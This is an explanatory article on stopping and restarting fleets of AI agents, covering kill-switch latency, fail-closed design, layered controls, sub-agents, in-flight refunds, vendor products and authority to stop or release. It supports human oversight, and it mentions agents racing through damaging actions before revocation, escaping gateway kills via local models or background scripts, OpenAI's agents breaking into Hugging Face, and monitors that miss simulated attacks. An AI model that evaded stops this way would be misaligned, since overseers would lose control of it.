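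Both the number of instances (N) and the rate at which each one acts (r) can rise during an emergency. If the runtime has already scaled up to 800 instances, each taking two actions a second, 60 seconds allows 96,000 actions. An agent stuck in a loop may act much faster than that, and AEGIS warns that an agent might rush through its most damaging actions first if it detects an approaching revocation. A rate limit at the enforcement point helps because it applies before the stop order arrives. If it limits each instance to one payment every ten seconds, the fleet of 500 can make at most 3,000 payments in a minute.

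The formula measures time from when someone gives the order, so it leaves out the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI wants to remove some of that time with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### When the stop list is unavailable

An enforcement point that can't read the stop list has to either fail closed, which halts healthy agents, or fail open, which means carrying on as if no stop were active. If it fails open, nobody can stop the agents until it can read the list again.

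Oswal and Cadeddu favour failing closed, because a control that fails open works only when nothing is wrong. They acknowledge that the control system must then be as reliable as the most critical agent that depends on it.

The choice depends on the cost of a halt, the cost of an emergency, and how often outages and emergencies overlap. Take the invented costs from the fraud example, and suppose the stop list is unavailable for four hours a year. If a halt costs $500 a minute, failing closed costs $120,000 a year. Suppose also that the shop has one 60-minute emergency a year, which costs $10,000 for every minute that nobody can stop the agents. If outages and emergencies are unrelated, they overlap by less than two seconds a year on average, so failing open costs about $270 a year and is clearly better.

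But outages and emergencies are often related. A runaway agent can overload the service that holds the stop list, and an attacker can block it deliberately. Failing closed becomes cheaper once the expected overlap exceeds 12 minutes a year, which happens if the 60-minute emergency has more than a 20 percent chance of making the list unavailable for the full hour. If the shop cuts its outages from four hours a year to 24 minutes, failing closed costs only $12,000 and the break-even chance falls to 2 percent. Failing closed therefore makes the most sense when the stop list is very reliable or when an attacker could block it.

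An enforcement point that loses contact can keep using its last copy of the list for a limited time, much as a computer uses a file under a lease. Suppose it reads the list every ten seconds and fails closed once its copy is 45 seconds old. Interruptions of less than 30 seconds then halt nothing, and a stop takes at most 45 seconds to apply, even at an enforcement point that has lost contact. AEGIS's 60-second ceiling practically requires a time limit like this, because no message can reach a disconnected enforcement point. It has to fail closed on its own to stop accepting actions in time.

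The shop can also treat actions differently during an outage, for example by making payments fail closed while letting parcel-status lookups continue. How it treats each action should depend on how much harm the action can do. Whether an action is read-only isn't a reliable test, because an agent that only reads customer records can still leak them if it has any way to pass them on.

### What each layer stops and what it misses

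A single control rarely stops everything an agent has started. Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so switching off one server doesn't stop them. The NCSC says that organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an autonomous agent. According to Turner, it also advises that this may require steps beyond stopping the AI process, such as restricting network access and interrupting the agent's communication with its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice appeared in a blog post on 20 August 2026 and that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

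| Layer | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse tool calls | Actions that pass through an enforcement point | Direct connections to a service, and scripts the agent has already started |
| Revoke credentials | New logins, and calls to services that check for revocation | Open sessions, and services that accept a credential until it expires |
| Cut network access | Contact with other machines | Damage on the agent's own machine |
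| Cut the link to the model | The choice of further steps | Steps already chosen, a second provider, and a model on the same machine |
| End the process | Whatever runs inside that process | Child processes, jobs on other machines, and restarts |
| Block relaunch | New copies on the machines or under the names that the block covers | Copies already running, and copies elsewhere or under another name |

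Suppose a refund instance has written a script that pays 400 claims and started it on another server. Cutting the link to the model won't stop the script, because the script doesn't need the model. Ending the agent's process won't stop it either, because the script runs in its own process on the other server. Revoking the payment key would stop the payments if the payment service checks the key each time.

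The order of the steps matters too. If the shop ends the processes before blocking relaunch, the supervisor starts new ones. If it cuts all network access first, logs stop arriving and later commands can't get through, so it needs to keep a separate connection for both. The shop should usually end the process last, after the other layers have stopped it from doing harm, because its memory may hold evidence of what it was doing. An agent that is deleting files on its own machine is an exception.

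Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also recommends keeping the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service separate where possible, so that an operator can cut one off without taking down the others. A proxy can hold an agent's credentials and add them to its requests, so the agent never sees them. The shop could then withdraw every key by shutting down one proxy, and the agent would have no copies to use elsewhere. The strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction allows no outside connections and runs the model locally. At that level, operators need a way to shut down the local model, because blocking an outside provider would have no effect.

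Layers add protection only if they can fail separately. If two layers each miss 2 percent of instances and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.04 percent. Out of 500 instances, that leaves an average of 0.2 running instead of ten. But if both layers wait for the same message, or the operator reaches both through the same login system, one fault can disable both.

### Sub-agents and agents nobody registered

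The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that some systems create sub-agents on their own to handle parts of a task. If each refund instance starts three helpers, and each helper starts three more, the fleet grows from 500 agents to 6,500. At two actions a second each, a 60-second delay in stopping them would allow 780,000 actions.

AEGIS leaves open how a kill should reach the permissions that a stopped agent has passed to other agents. Recording the full chain of delegation in every permission is better than passing the stop from each agent to the agents it created. When an agent proposes an action, the enforcement point can then check whether any agent in the chain is on the stop list. This needs no messages between agents, and it also catches agents started after the stop order. If the stop is instead passed from agent to agent, the delays add up, a single broken link leaves every agent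 below it running, and the order depends on an agent that may be out of control to pass it on. Starting an agent should itself require authorisation, so that a stopped agent can't create new ones.

Letting helpers keep their own permissions, as AEGIS does, prevents one stop from disabling unrelated work. But if an attacker has taken over the first agent, that agent may already have passed malicious instructions to a helper, which can still carry them out using its own permissions. The shop should then also stop every helper that received instructions from the compromised agent, at least until somebody has read those instructions.

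AEGIS leaves how to stop agents in other organisations to its next version. If the refund agent has asked a courier company's agent to intercept a parcel, the shop can withdraw the permissions it granted but can't halt the courier's agent. The shop needs an agreement with the courier about who handles stop requests and how fast they act, with short-lived permissions as a backup.

Unregistered agents are harder to stop, because an order that names an agent can't cover one that isn't on any list. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest looking for disagreements between the code that creates agents, the systems that run them, and the credentials they hold. For example, a running program with a credential that appears nowhere in the company's code deserves urgent attention. Their scanner for finding agents is a tested library, but the running system doesn't call it yet.

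Controls on shared resources can stop an unregistered agent without identifying it. If company machines can reach model providers only through one gateway, closing it cuts off every agent on those machines that uses an outside model. The NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones, which limits what an unknown agent can reach. It also encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to identify, for instance by using internet addresses that others can trace to the owner. An outsider who notices an agent misbehaving can then contact the owner, even if the owner didn't know the agent was running.

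### What commercial kill switches stop

Vendors use the name "kill switch" for several products that act on different layers. CrowdStrike, a US security company, launched its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. Its press release says that an administrator can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from restarting, and cut off its access to the company network. Termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", according to the release, where the endpoint is the computer that runs the agent. At launch, the product could block an agent's access to its models through a gateway, but controls on endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still in development, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike's blog (2026) also describes the launch version as control over model access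 and a foundation for wider containment.

In a second release, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that tools that only watch the network miss an agent that runs a model on its own machine. The argument is good, but it also applies to a kill switch that works only at the gateway. Until the endpoint version arrives, an agent with a local model could presumably keep running after an administrator presses the switch.

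The table adds three competitors that TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes briefly. The second column lists claimed capabilities, not test results.

| Product | Claimed effect | What a buyer should find out |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Blocks model access at launch, with termination on the endpoint to follow | Whether an agent with a local model keeps running |
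| JetStream Security | Disables one agent without disrupting other AI work | Whether the agent's helpers stop too |
| Straiker Agentic Kill Switch | Suspends an agent, revokes its access to tools and data, or takes it offline | Whether sessions that are already open end |
| Trust3 AI Agent DOS | Stops an agent by hand, or automatically when its security score falls too low | How often the score is wrong |

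CrowdStrike advertises termination "in real time", which is too vague for a buyer to work out how many actions an agent could still take after a stop command.

Some products also try to find agents that nobody registered. Verdict reports that CrowdStrike says its Falcon Guardian platform, which includes a kill switch, discovers unknown agents on Windows and macOS and lists who deployed them. If this works, an administrator could stop a home-made refund script on an employee's Windows laptop, but might miss a copy on a Linux server.

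Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. He's right that a kill switch doesn't identify which agent to stop, although a global stop partly avoids this problem when halting every agent is acceptable. But stopping an agent is harder than he suggests if it has helpers, background scripts or a local model.

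A buyer can test a kill switch before signing a contract. The test could use an agent that writes a line to a log every second, starts one helper and one background script that do the same, and switches to a local model if it loses its usual one. After someone presses the switch, the log shows which of them are still running and how long the others took to stop.

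## Actions already under way when the stop arrives

When the shop's global stop takes effect at 14:00, some refunds are waiting in a queue, some are on their way to the payment service, and some have left one account without reaching another. These are *in-flight actions*, which an agent has submitted or begun but not finished when the stop takes effect. The enforcement points can refuse later actions, but the shop still has to decide what to do about those in flight.

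### Where each action stands

| State at 14:00 | In the refund agent | Rule in the AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Queued | A refund is waiting its turn | Evaluate it again before it proceeds |
| Awaiting approval | A $500 refund is in a manager's queue | Evaluate it again before it proceeds |
| Submitted | The enforcement point has the proposal but hasn't acted on it | Refuse it |
| Half done | The payment service has started the refund | No separate rule |
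| Completed | The customer has the money | Leave it in place and keep the record |

For a stopped agent, the new evaluation can only end in refusal, even if a manager clicks "approve" at 14:05. The table follows the principle that revocation should prevent further actions but not undo completed ones. Fatmi makes the same distinction. An operator can revoke a permit that the policy engine has already issued, and nobody can use it afterwards, but actions completed before the revocation stand.

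AEGIS treats an action as executed once the gateway has allowed it and the tool call is complete. A refund that the payment service is still processing when the stop arrives doesn't yet count as executed, but the gateway has already allowed it and can no longer block it.

Checking again just before the action narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, tested a controller that does this on 42 scripted cases. In one, an insurance agent approves a $4,800 payout under a $5,000 limit, and then a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Later events invalidated 15 approvals. The controller held back 14 of those actions, but in the other case the event came after it had released the action and before the action took effect, so the action had to be undone afterward. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so this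 result is only weak evidence of how the controller would perform in real systems. The extra checks also made more work for human reviewers, who were sent 14 of 43 proposed actions, compared with 5 under a system that checked only once.

The enforcement point also has to process stop orders and actions in a single sequence. Otherwise it might check the stop list, receive the stop five milliseconds later, and then send the payment anyway. Bhadane and colleagues require that no relevant event can occur between the last check and the dispatch. Each action then falls either before or after the stop, and staff can tell from the log which ones to review.

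If the connection drops after the runtime has sent a payment, the money may or may not have moved. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives such jobs their own status, UNKNOWN, and requires the caller to look up the existing job before sending it again. This works if every request carries an *idempotency key*, a unique label that lets the receiving service detect a repeat. In their prototype, 200 operations sent from several threads at once had exactly 200 effects. In Fatmi's prototype, a million duplicate requests caused no action to run twice. Both results come from software that the researchers controlled. If the shop's payment service ignores idempotency keys, the shop may discover a double payment only when it reconciles its accounts.

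### Cutting the power or braking first

A halted system should end up in a *safe state*, the condition in which it does least harm. Cutting the power doesn't always put it there, so machine builders use the stop categories of IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts power at once, while a category 1 stop keeps power on while the machine brakes and cuts it afterwards (Schneider Electric, *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*).

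In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it comes to rest. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* recommends category 1 for machines with a lot of momentum, where an abrupt stop could injure people or damage the machine. Category 2 leaves the power on after the stop, and wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for emergencies.

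| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power off at once | Enforcement points refuse everything, and the runtime ends the process |
| 1 | Brake, then power off | The agent can do nothing more, a separate program brings open tasks to a safe state within a time limit, and then everything stops |
| 2 | Stop with the power on | The agent pauses and keeps its credentials and sessions |

Even category 0 doesn't end all movement immediately. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a drive that loses power coasts to a stop. Similarly, the payment service will keep processing any request it accepted before the agent was stopped. The pause in the last row suits planned maintenance, but in an emergency it would leave live credentials with an agent that an attacker may control.

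Kollmorgen, which makes industrial drives, advises choosing the stop category through a risk assessment of the machine and giving category 0 priority over category 1. Owners of agents could do the same. An agent that is deleting files needs an immediate stop because it deletes more data every second it runs. The refund agent could have a controlled stop of up to, say, 30 seconds, which the person on duty could cut short with an immediate stop.

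### Microsoft's kill procedure

Microsoft's hypervisor draft has both kinds of ending. A session that closes normally completes its in-flight operations first. A kill follows a different procedure:

1. The kill switch looks for a substitute agent registered for the session.
2. If there is one, it hands over each unfinished step.
3. If the handover fails, it marks the steps for compensation.
4. It calls the agent's termination routine and waits for a limited time, five seconds by default.
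5. It records the agent, the reason, the time, the handovers, whether compensation was necessary, and whether the agent actually terminated.
6. It removes the agent and any substitute from its register.

The last item in the record matters most, because a kill can finish with "terminated = false". This happens if nobody registered a termination routine, or if the routine takes too long or crashes. The kill switch still produces a complete record with its own number and time, so a dashboard that counted these records would show a successful kill while the agent kept working.

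If the shop relied on this routine alone, its 500 instances could take 5,000 actions during the five-second wait. If it ran the routine on one instance at a time and every call timed out, the last wait would end almost 42 minutes after the stop order. The shop should therefore block the agents at the enforcement point, then run the kill procedure, and treat every "terminated = false" as an alarm that someone has to clear.

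The draft offers little guidance on failed kills. Its section on failures lists them under "Fail Closed", although the agent keeps running. A conforming implementation must record the failure but need not try again or stop the agent another way. A second attempt may even be harder, because step 6 takes the agent off the register after a failed kill too, and the attempt could then fail for lack of a termination routine. Quarantine would be the natural fallback, but the reference implementation doesn't enforce it. The kill switch is not among the six subjects in the draft's security section.

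Because the handover comes before the termination, two agents may work on the same refund for a while. If the termination then fails, both can carry on, and the customer may get the money twice. Blocking the old agent before the handover prevents this.

The toolkit's public preview is simpler than the draft. According to Microsoft's tutorial *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, the preview never hands a step to a substitute and marks every unfinished step "compensated". Real handovers need the enterprise edition. The tutorial's list of what a kill returns has no "terminated" field. Its opening example kills an agent without registering a termination routine and then describes the agent as terminated, whereas under the draft the same call would return "terminated = false". In another example, the caller supplies only step and workflow identifiers, and each step comes back as "compensated". Anyone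 using the preview should check that some program actually undoes the steps given that status.

### A refund that is half paid

Suppose the shop pays each refund in two steps. It moves $40 from its refund account to a clearing account, then credits the customer's card from there. If the fleet pays 50 refunds a second and the gap between the steps lasts two seconds, about 100 refunds, totaling about $4,000, are between the two steps when the stop arrives.

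The shop can leave the money where it is, finish the payment, or send the money back to the refund account. The best choice depends on how likely the refund is to be fraudulent. The table uses invented costs of $40 for a fraudulent payment, $3 for making an honest customer wait, and $8 for sorting out an abandoned refund by hand, including the customer's wait.

| Response | Cost per refund if 1% are fraudulent | Cost per refund if 30% are fraudulent |
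|---|---|---|
| Halt and leave it | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Finish the payment | $0.40 | $12.00 |
| Send the money back | $2.97 | $2.10 |

Finishing is cheaper than sending the money back if fewer than about 7 percent of the refunds are fraudulent. The share would be that low if the shop stopped the agent for a reason unrelated to payments, such as a fault in its emails. After the bank's call about a fraud ring, finishing would complete the payments the shop wants to prevent. Leaving the money alone is the most expensive response in one column and the second most expensive in the other, but it requires no knowledge of what happened, so it's the right place to start when the records are unclear.

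Whichever response it chooses, the shop must first ask the payment service whether the credit went through. If the stop arrived after the runtime sent the request but before it received a reply, the customer may already have the $40. Sending the money back would then leave the clearing account $40 short, and repeating the credit might pay the customer twice.

Microsoft's draft doesn't clearly cover this case. Its kill procedure deals with steps in progress, which here means the credit but not the completed debit. Undoing only the credit would leave the $40 in the clearing account. The draft's rule for undoing completed steps applies when a step has failed after all its retries. The draft leaves open whether a kill counts as such a failure, so an implementer has to decide and then test the decision with a half-paid refund.

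### Undoing work while the stop is active

The stop overrides every other automated decision, but the $40 can still be sent back during the stop if the halted agent plays no part. A separate recovery program can do this. It has its own identity and permissions, so the stop can leave it running without making an exception for the agent. Bhadane and colleagues likewise treat undoing an effect as a different operation from refusal, rather than a stronger form of it, and require a separate authorised policy for it.

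The recovery program therefore belongs on the shop's short list of programs that keep running during a stop, provided that it can do very little. It should be ordinary code with no language model in it, so that a sentence planted in a customer's message can't influence it. It should take its facts from the payment service's records, because an agent under an attacker's control may have written false notes about its own work. It should be able to return money only to the account it came from, and only once for each refund. A person must also be able to halt the program, and an immediate stop should halt it automatically.

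This arrangement can't help with an action that nobody can reverse. If the agent has emailed a customer someone else's address, the shop can apologise and warn the person affected, but it can't take the email back. Microsoft's draft asks developers to declare whether each action is fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and how long any reversal remains possible. The longest period it accepts is 24 hours, and the default is zero. If the shop's bank would take back a mistaken transfer for three days, a developer could record only 24 hours.

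The shop can reduce the problem by putting the irreversible step last and checking the stop list directly before it. Debiting its own account before crediting the card follows that order, but sending the confirmation email before either step does not.

An undo can also do damage if the data has changed since the action. If the agent changed a delivery address at 13:59 and the customer corrected it at 14:03, restoring the address from before 13:59 would wipe out the correction. The recovery program should compare the current value with the one the agent left, and pass the case to staff if they differ. The draft has no rule for an undo that fails, for example because the payment service is down, but the program should pass those cases to staff too.

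A substitute may share the fault, as an older version may after a rollback. Another instance of version 12 would read the same customer message and pay twice. The draft's kill procedure sets no conditions on which agent may act as a substitute. An attacker who controlled a registered substitute might want the first agent killed, because its unfinished work would then pass to the attacker. During a global stop, no substitute can take over because they have all stopped too.

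Where a handover does make sense, Wang and colleagues say it should come with a record of the objects concerned, the actual changes so far, and anything still unresolved. The receiving agent has to check these for itself and obtain its own permission, because a permission granted to one agent doesn't pass to the next. For a half-paid refund, the receiving agent would look up the debit at the payment service instead of trusting a note that it had happened.

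### When a permit expires during a job

An expiry, like a stop, can take effect while an agent is working. Suppose version 12 begins a two-hour job that goes through 40,000 old claims and lists customers who received too little. If version 12's 90-day evaluation lapses after an hour, the job loses its permission halfway through.

Wang and colleagues separate the question of how long a job may run from whether anyone may use its results. They consider engineering agents, which change designs and run simulations that may take a long time. Killing a simulation because its permit has expired could permanently destroy intermediate results. Their framework therefore allows the job to finish but isolates its output. The system then decides whether anyone may use the output, under the rules and data that apply at that point. Renewing the permit during the job requires fresh checks, and a job that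 is still running isn't a reason to renew it.

One test used a simulation of coolant flowing through a plate that cools a battery. The run took about 91 seconds, but its permit lasted only 60. The result passed the numerical checks, and two simpler versions of the control software accepted it without checking whether the permit was still valid. Two stricter versions isolated the result first, then accepted it if the official design was still the same and sent it back for rework if the design had changed.

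In a separate timing test, the permit expired before the run finished in 199 of 200 runs, and the software isolated the result each time. The other run finished before its permit expired and went through normally. These tests used a prototype under conditions the researchers set, and they don't show how long a permit should last.

The method suits the shop's list of underpaid customers because the list has no effect until someone acts on it. The job can finish, and staff or version 13 can check the list against the current refund policy before paying anyone. The method wouldn't suit a job that pays each customer as it goes, because there would be no output left to isolate at the end. That kind of job needs a valid permit for every payment. When the evaluation lapses, the enforcement point blocks the next payment, and the log shows which customers haven't been paid.

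How the shop should handle the job also depends on why it stopped the agent. An expiry doesn't suggest that the job is harmful, so the shop loses little beyond computing time by letting it run in isolation. If the shop stopped the agent because an attacker may control it, the job could be copying customer data while it appears to compare claims. Wang and colleagues call for a stop or a human takeover for hazardous or unauthorised operations, and after a takeover the agent loses its earlier permission to make changes. The shop would then end the job and lose an hour's work.

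## Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

The person on duty ordered the 14:00 stop because the shop's bank had phoned. A program could also have triggered a stop, for instance when payments to the same customers doubled. It would have reacted within seconds at any hour, but only to changes in what it measured.

TechTarget describes the manual stop button as a last resort for faults that the automatic responses miss, so pressing it usually halts everything. Automatic *circuit breakers* monitor one quantity, such as spending on the model, and can halt just the part causing the problem.

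According to Axios, an AI monitor alerts OpenAI's staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. But the refund fleet would take 1.8 million actions in that time, and a deadline that relies on people may not stop anything if they sleep through the alert. When an agent can do damage this quickly, a program should stop it first and people should investigate afterwards.

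### One threshold rule in full

Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches*, the documentation for an agent-monitoring tool, includes this rule:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | auto-kill-on-high-cost |
| Metric | Cost per minute |
| Condition | Greater than $5 |
| Action | Kill that agent |
| Severity | Critical |

Each time the tool takes a snapshot of its metrics, it compares every agent's cost with the limit. It kills any agent over the limit and sends an alert, while the other agents keep running. A killed agent stays stopped until someone revives it, even after a restart if the operator has set the tool to save and reload its state.

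The rule would catch an agent stuck in a loop of expensive model calls. It would miss the double refunds, because a fraudulent refund costs no more in model fees than a legitimate one. It would also miss 500 instances each spending $4.99 a minute, or about $2,500 in total. The shop therefore also needs a limit on money paid out, and fleet-wide versions of both limits.

It also needs to check whether a kill actually stops the agent. After a kill, the tool's record() function drops the agent's events but returns the same empty value as before, so the return value doesn't signal the runtime to stop. The runtime apparently has to check with the tool whether an agent has been killed and then block the action itself. Otherwise, the agent could keep paying refunds that the monitor no longer records.

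A second rule on the page kills every agent when an event count passes 10,000. If each action counts as one event and the counter never resets, a healthy refund instance would trigger the shutdown after 83 minutes. An attacker could trigger it sooner by flooding one agent with messages.

A high reading from one agent is usually a reason to stop only that agent. According to TechTarget, slight data drift, a faulty endpoint and unplanned spending don't warrant a global stop. The threshold for a global stop should be evidence that a fault is shared or spreading, or that narrower stops have failed. Such evidence includes actions that continue after a stop, a break-in at the identity service, and agents communicating through an unapproved channel. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that testing agents one at a time can miss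 what several accomplish together.

Several agents crossing their own limits at once is another sign. Suppose each of the 500 instances has a one in 10,000 chance of crossing its limit by accident in any hour. If the accidents are independent, three or more instances would cross in the same hour about once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. Three in an hour therefore suggest a common cause, although it may be harmless, such as a sale that makes every instance busier.

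### How likely the harm must be

Let p be the chance that the agents will do real harm if they carry on, L the loss that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of a needless halt. Carrying on costs pL on average. Stopping costs (1 − p)C on average, because the halt is wasted only if there was no danger. Stopping is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(C + L)

In the fraud example, a halt costs $500 a minute and the fraud costs $10,000 a minute. A needless halt of 40 minutes costs $20,000, and a stop that prevents 48 minutes of fraud saves $480,000. Stopping is justified if the chance that the bank is right exceeds 20,000/(20,000 + 480,000), or 4 percent. The person on duty put that chance at 20 percent, so the stop was justified.

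When the chance that a stop is needed is exactly 4 percent, 24 out of 25 stops are needless, but stopping the agent costs no more on average than letting it run. If a manager treats every needless stop as a mistake, staff will learn to wait too long.

The formula gives a narrow stop a lower threshold when the stop reduces C by a larger percentage than L. Suppose that halting only payments costs $2,000 and prevents 90 percent of the loss, or $432,000. The threshold for that stop is below 0.5 percent. Halting everything else would cost another $18,000 and save at most another $48,000, so it makes sense only if p is above 27 percent. Between those two thresholds, the payment stop is the best choice.

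The advantage of a partial stop depends on knowing where the fault is. If the person on duty is only 50 percent sure that halting payments would help, halting them prevents $216,000 on average, and a full stop is better once p passes 6.4 percent. Stopping one instance picked at random has no advantage, because it divides both C and L by 500 and leaves the threshold at 4 percent.

A faster restart also lowers C. If the shop could recover from a false alarm in 20 minutes instead of 40, the threshold would fall to about 2 percent, and staff could stop the agents on weaker evidence.

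### Where the estimates are weakest

The least reliable number is p. An agent's own confidence can't substitute for it. Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* argues that confidence measures the model's certainty about a prediction, not whether the action is safe or authorised. Security alarms don't measure p directly either. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes ordinary coding agents that trigger detection rules written for intruders, because agents and intruders both install software and try another way in when something fails.

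A lack of alarms from a monitor isn't strong evidence of safety. Axios reports that when Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks escaped every time and only eight were caught every time. If the person on duty puts p at 10 percent and a monitor that misses half of all attacks then raises no alarm, p falls only to about 5.3 percent, which is still above the threshold.

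L depends on how long the harm would otherwise continue, which nobody knows at the time, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide. If the true loss is half or twice the $480,000, the threshold moves to about 8 or 2 percent, so a 20 percent chance of harm still justifies the stop. The estimate matters more for rare disasters, where the expected loss is a tiny p times an enormous L and both are guesses.

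People tend to underestimate C because they count only the lost minutes. Cerbos' *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch* gives the example of an agent that helps decide insurance claims, where a halt creates a backlog against deadlines that regulators care about. Cerbos sells access-control software, so it has an interest in milder controls, but the harm is real. Frequent halts also do harm later. According to the Finnish outlet ETN, the security company Check Point warns that users eventually work around controls that interrupt them too readily.

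### Who holds the switch

The costs also explain why a program may stop an agent but only an authorised person may release it. In the fraud example, a wrong decision to stop costs $20,000 and a wrong decision to release costs $480,000, so a release needs better evidence than a stop. Cohorte AI's rules can kill agents but never revive them. However, the documented revive command takes only the agent's name, so any program that can run it could restart a stopped agent. The shop would have to add its own identity check to restrict restarts to authorised people.

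The AEGIS draft suggests that a senior person confirm an order to stop an agent, but it also forbids any deferral. The wording partly resolves this conflict, because confirmation is a "SHOULD" and the ban on deferral is a "MUST". In the draft's worked example, the head of the security team gives the order alone and nobody confirms it.

Comparing costs also favors stopping the agents before the order is confirmed. If the shop stops them at once and the senior person rejects the order ten minutes later, the halt costs $5,000. If the shop waits ten minutes for confirmation and the danger is real, the fraud costs $100,000. Waiting is cheaper only if fewer than about one stop order in 21 is genuine. The stop should also stay active if the senior person never answers, or an attacker could end it by keeping that person off the phone.

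The shop can approve in advance which roles may stop an agent, so that nobody has to ask for permission during an emergency. A support worker might be able to stop one session, an engineer one version, and the person on duty everything. An automatic rule also needs advance approval, with its own identity and a fixed scope, because the AEGIS record of a kill must name whoever authorised it.

Several people should hold the broadest role. Suppose each holder answers within a minute 70 percent of the time and has a 1 percent chance each year of having their login stolen.

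| Who must agree | Chance of an answer within a minute | Yearly chance that thieves can act |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 70% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 78% | 0.03% |

The middle row suits a stop, because delay is the main danger, and the last row suits a release, which can wait and does more harm in the wrong hands. The figures hold only if the holders are independent. Three people who sit in the same meeting and log in through the same system are closer to one holder than to three, so at least one should work in another team and log in through a different system.

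Reviewing a decision afterwards adds no delay. JetStream Security, a vendor, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which students monitored an automated system. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their decisions followed bad advice less often and noticed more of what the automation had missed. This may not carry over to an engineer on call at night, but it suggests that the shop should review decisions not to stop as well as decisions to stop, because fewer people will press the button if only those who press it have to explain themselves.

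Review can't deter someone who doesn't expect to be identified, or who wants the shop to close for an afternoon.

### Using the switch as a weapon

An attacker who can activate the kill switch can deny service to every customer without breaking anything else. The attacker could steal a holder's login, but triggering an automatic rule may be easier. If the shop adopted the $5 rule, a rival could stop the refund agent without a login by sending it enormous messages until its model costs passed the limit.

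The best protection is to limit an automatic stop to what the evidence covers. If one customer's messages cause the high cost, the rule should halt only that customer's session. Limits on message length and on the number of claims per account also make the trick harder. For an automatic global stop, the shop can require signals from several unconnected sources, such as the payment service and the fraud filter, so that flooding one agent isn't enough to trigger it. A person with the right role should still be able to stop everything on their own judgement.

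An agent shouldn't have the authority to stop other agents unless its task requires it, because a planted instruction could turn that authority against them. The organization running the agents also has to plan for a false stop as carefully as for a real one, because an attacker who can cause a 40-minute halt with one message will probably do it again the next day. Cohorte AI recommends practising the revive command, since an agent that nobody knows how to restart is itself an incident.

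### Bringing an agent back

The shop should begin by finding the cause, which determines the repair. If someone stole a key, for example, a new prompt won't help.

The agent then needs new credentials. AEGIS rules out reinstating the old permissions because the record would show access revoked and then renewed with no new decision in between. TechTarget adds that the operator may have to replace secrets and invalidate stored context, and favours restarting the whole environment over cleaning it up. An agent restarted with its old memory could still contain the fraudsters' sentence.

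Next, the shop should re-evaluate the agent by replaying the sentence that caused the double payments, along with reworded versions and versions hidden in attached documents. It should then repeat its usual tests in case the repair broke something else. If the fraud doesn't resume, that doesn't show the repair worked, since the fraudsters may have left when the agent stopped responding.

The shop should also retest the stop. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill in which an employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded all of it. Homeland Security Newswire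 calls for such drills to cover agents working together and to take place before the agents get access to any system.

Restarting the agent in stages limits the damage if the repair has failed. The shop could first let the agent look up orders, then let five of its 500 instances pay refunds. If the fraud were spread evenly over the fleet, the shop would lose $100 a minute instead of $10,000. Assuming one action in 20 is a payment, the five instances would make about 1,800 payments in an hour. If none were duplicates, the shop could be 95 percent confident that the rate of duplicate payments was below about 0.17 percent. Tsipursky would widen permissions only after tests like this succeed.

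OpenAI restarted in a similar way after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In its research clusters, it had paused the runs where frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then ranked the workloads by risk and judged each one separately. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. The largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August, although smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

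### Detecting and preventing harm

The stopping formula supports Ariel Parnes of Mitiga's objection in Cybernews that knowing which agent to stop is harder than stopping it. If the evidence identifies one refund instance, halting it costs about $40. Otherwise, the shop has to halt all 500 for $20,000. The shop can have that evidence only if each instance has its own identity, and OpenAI's guidance for security leaders lists treating agents as identifiable actors among its five principles. Detection also adds to the bill, since OpenAI's new monitoring raises the computing cost of the work it covers by about 20 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

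TechInformed's *AI kill switch misses the point* goes further and calls reliance on a kill switch a basic mistake, because a properly governed agent never receives a task outside policy. Prevention is better where it works, but a switch is useful against harms that the policy's writers didn't foresee. The shop's policy allowed each of the fraudulent refunds, and nobody had thought to forbid the sentence that triggered them.

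### Steering an agent back to its task

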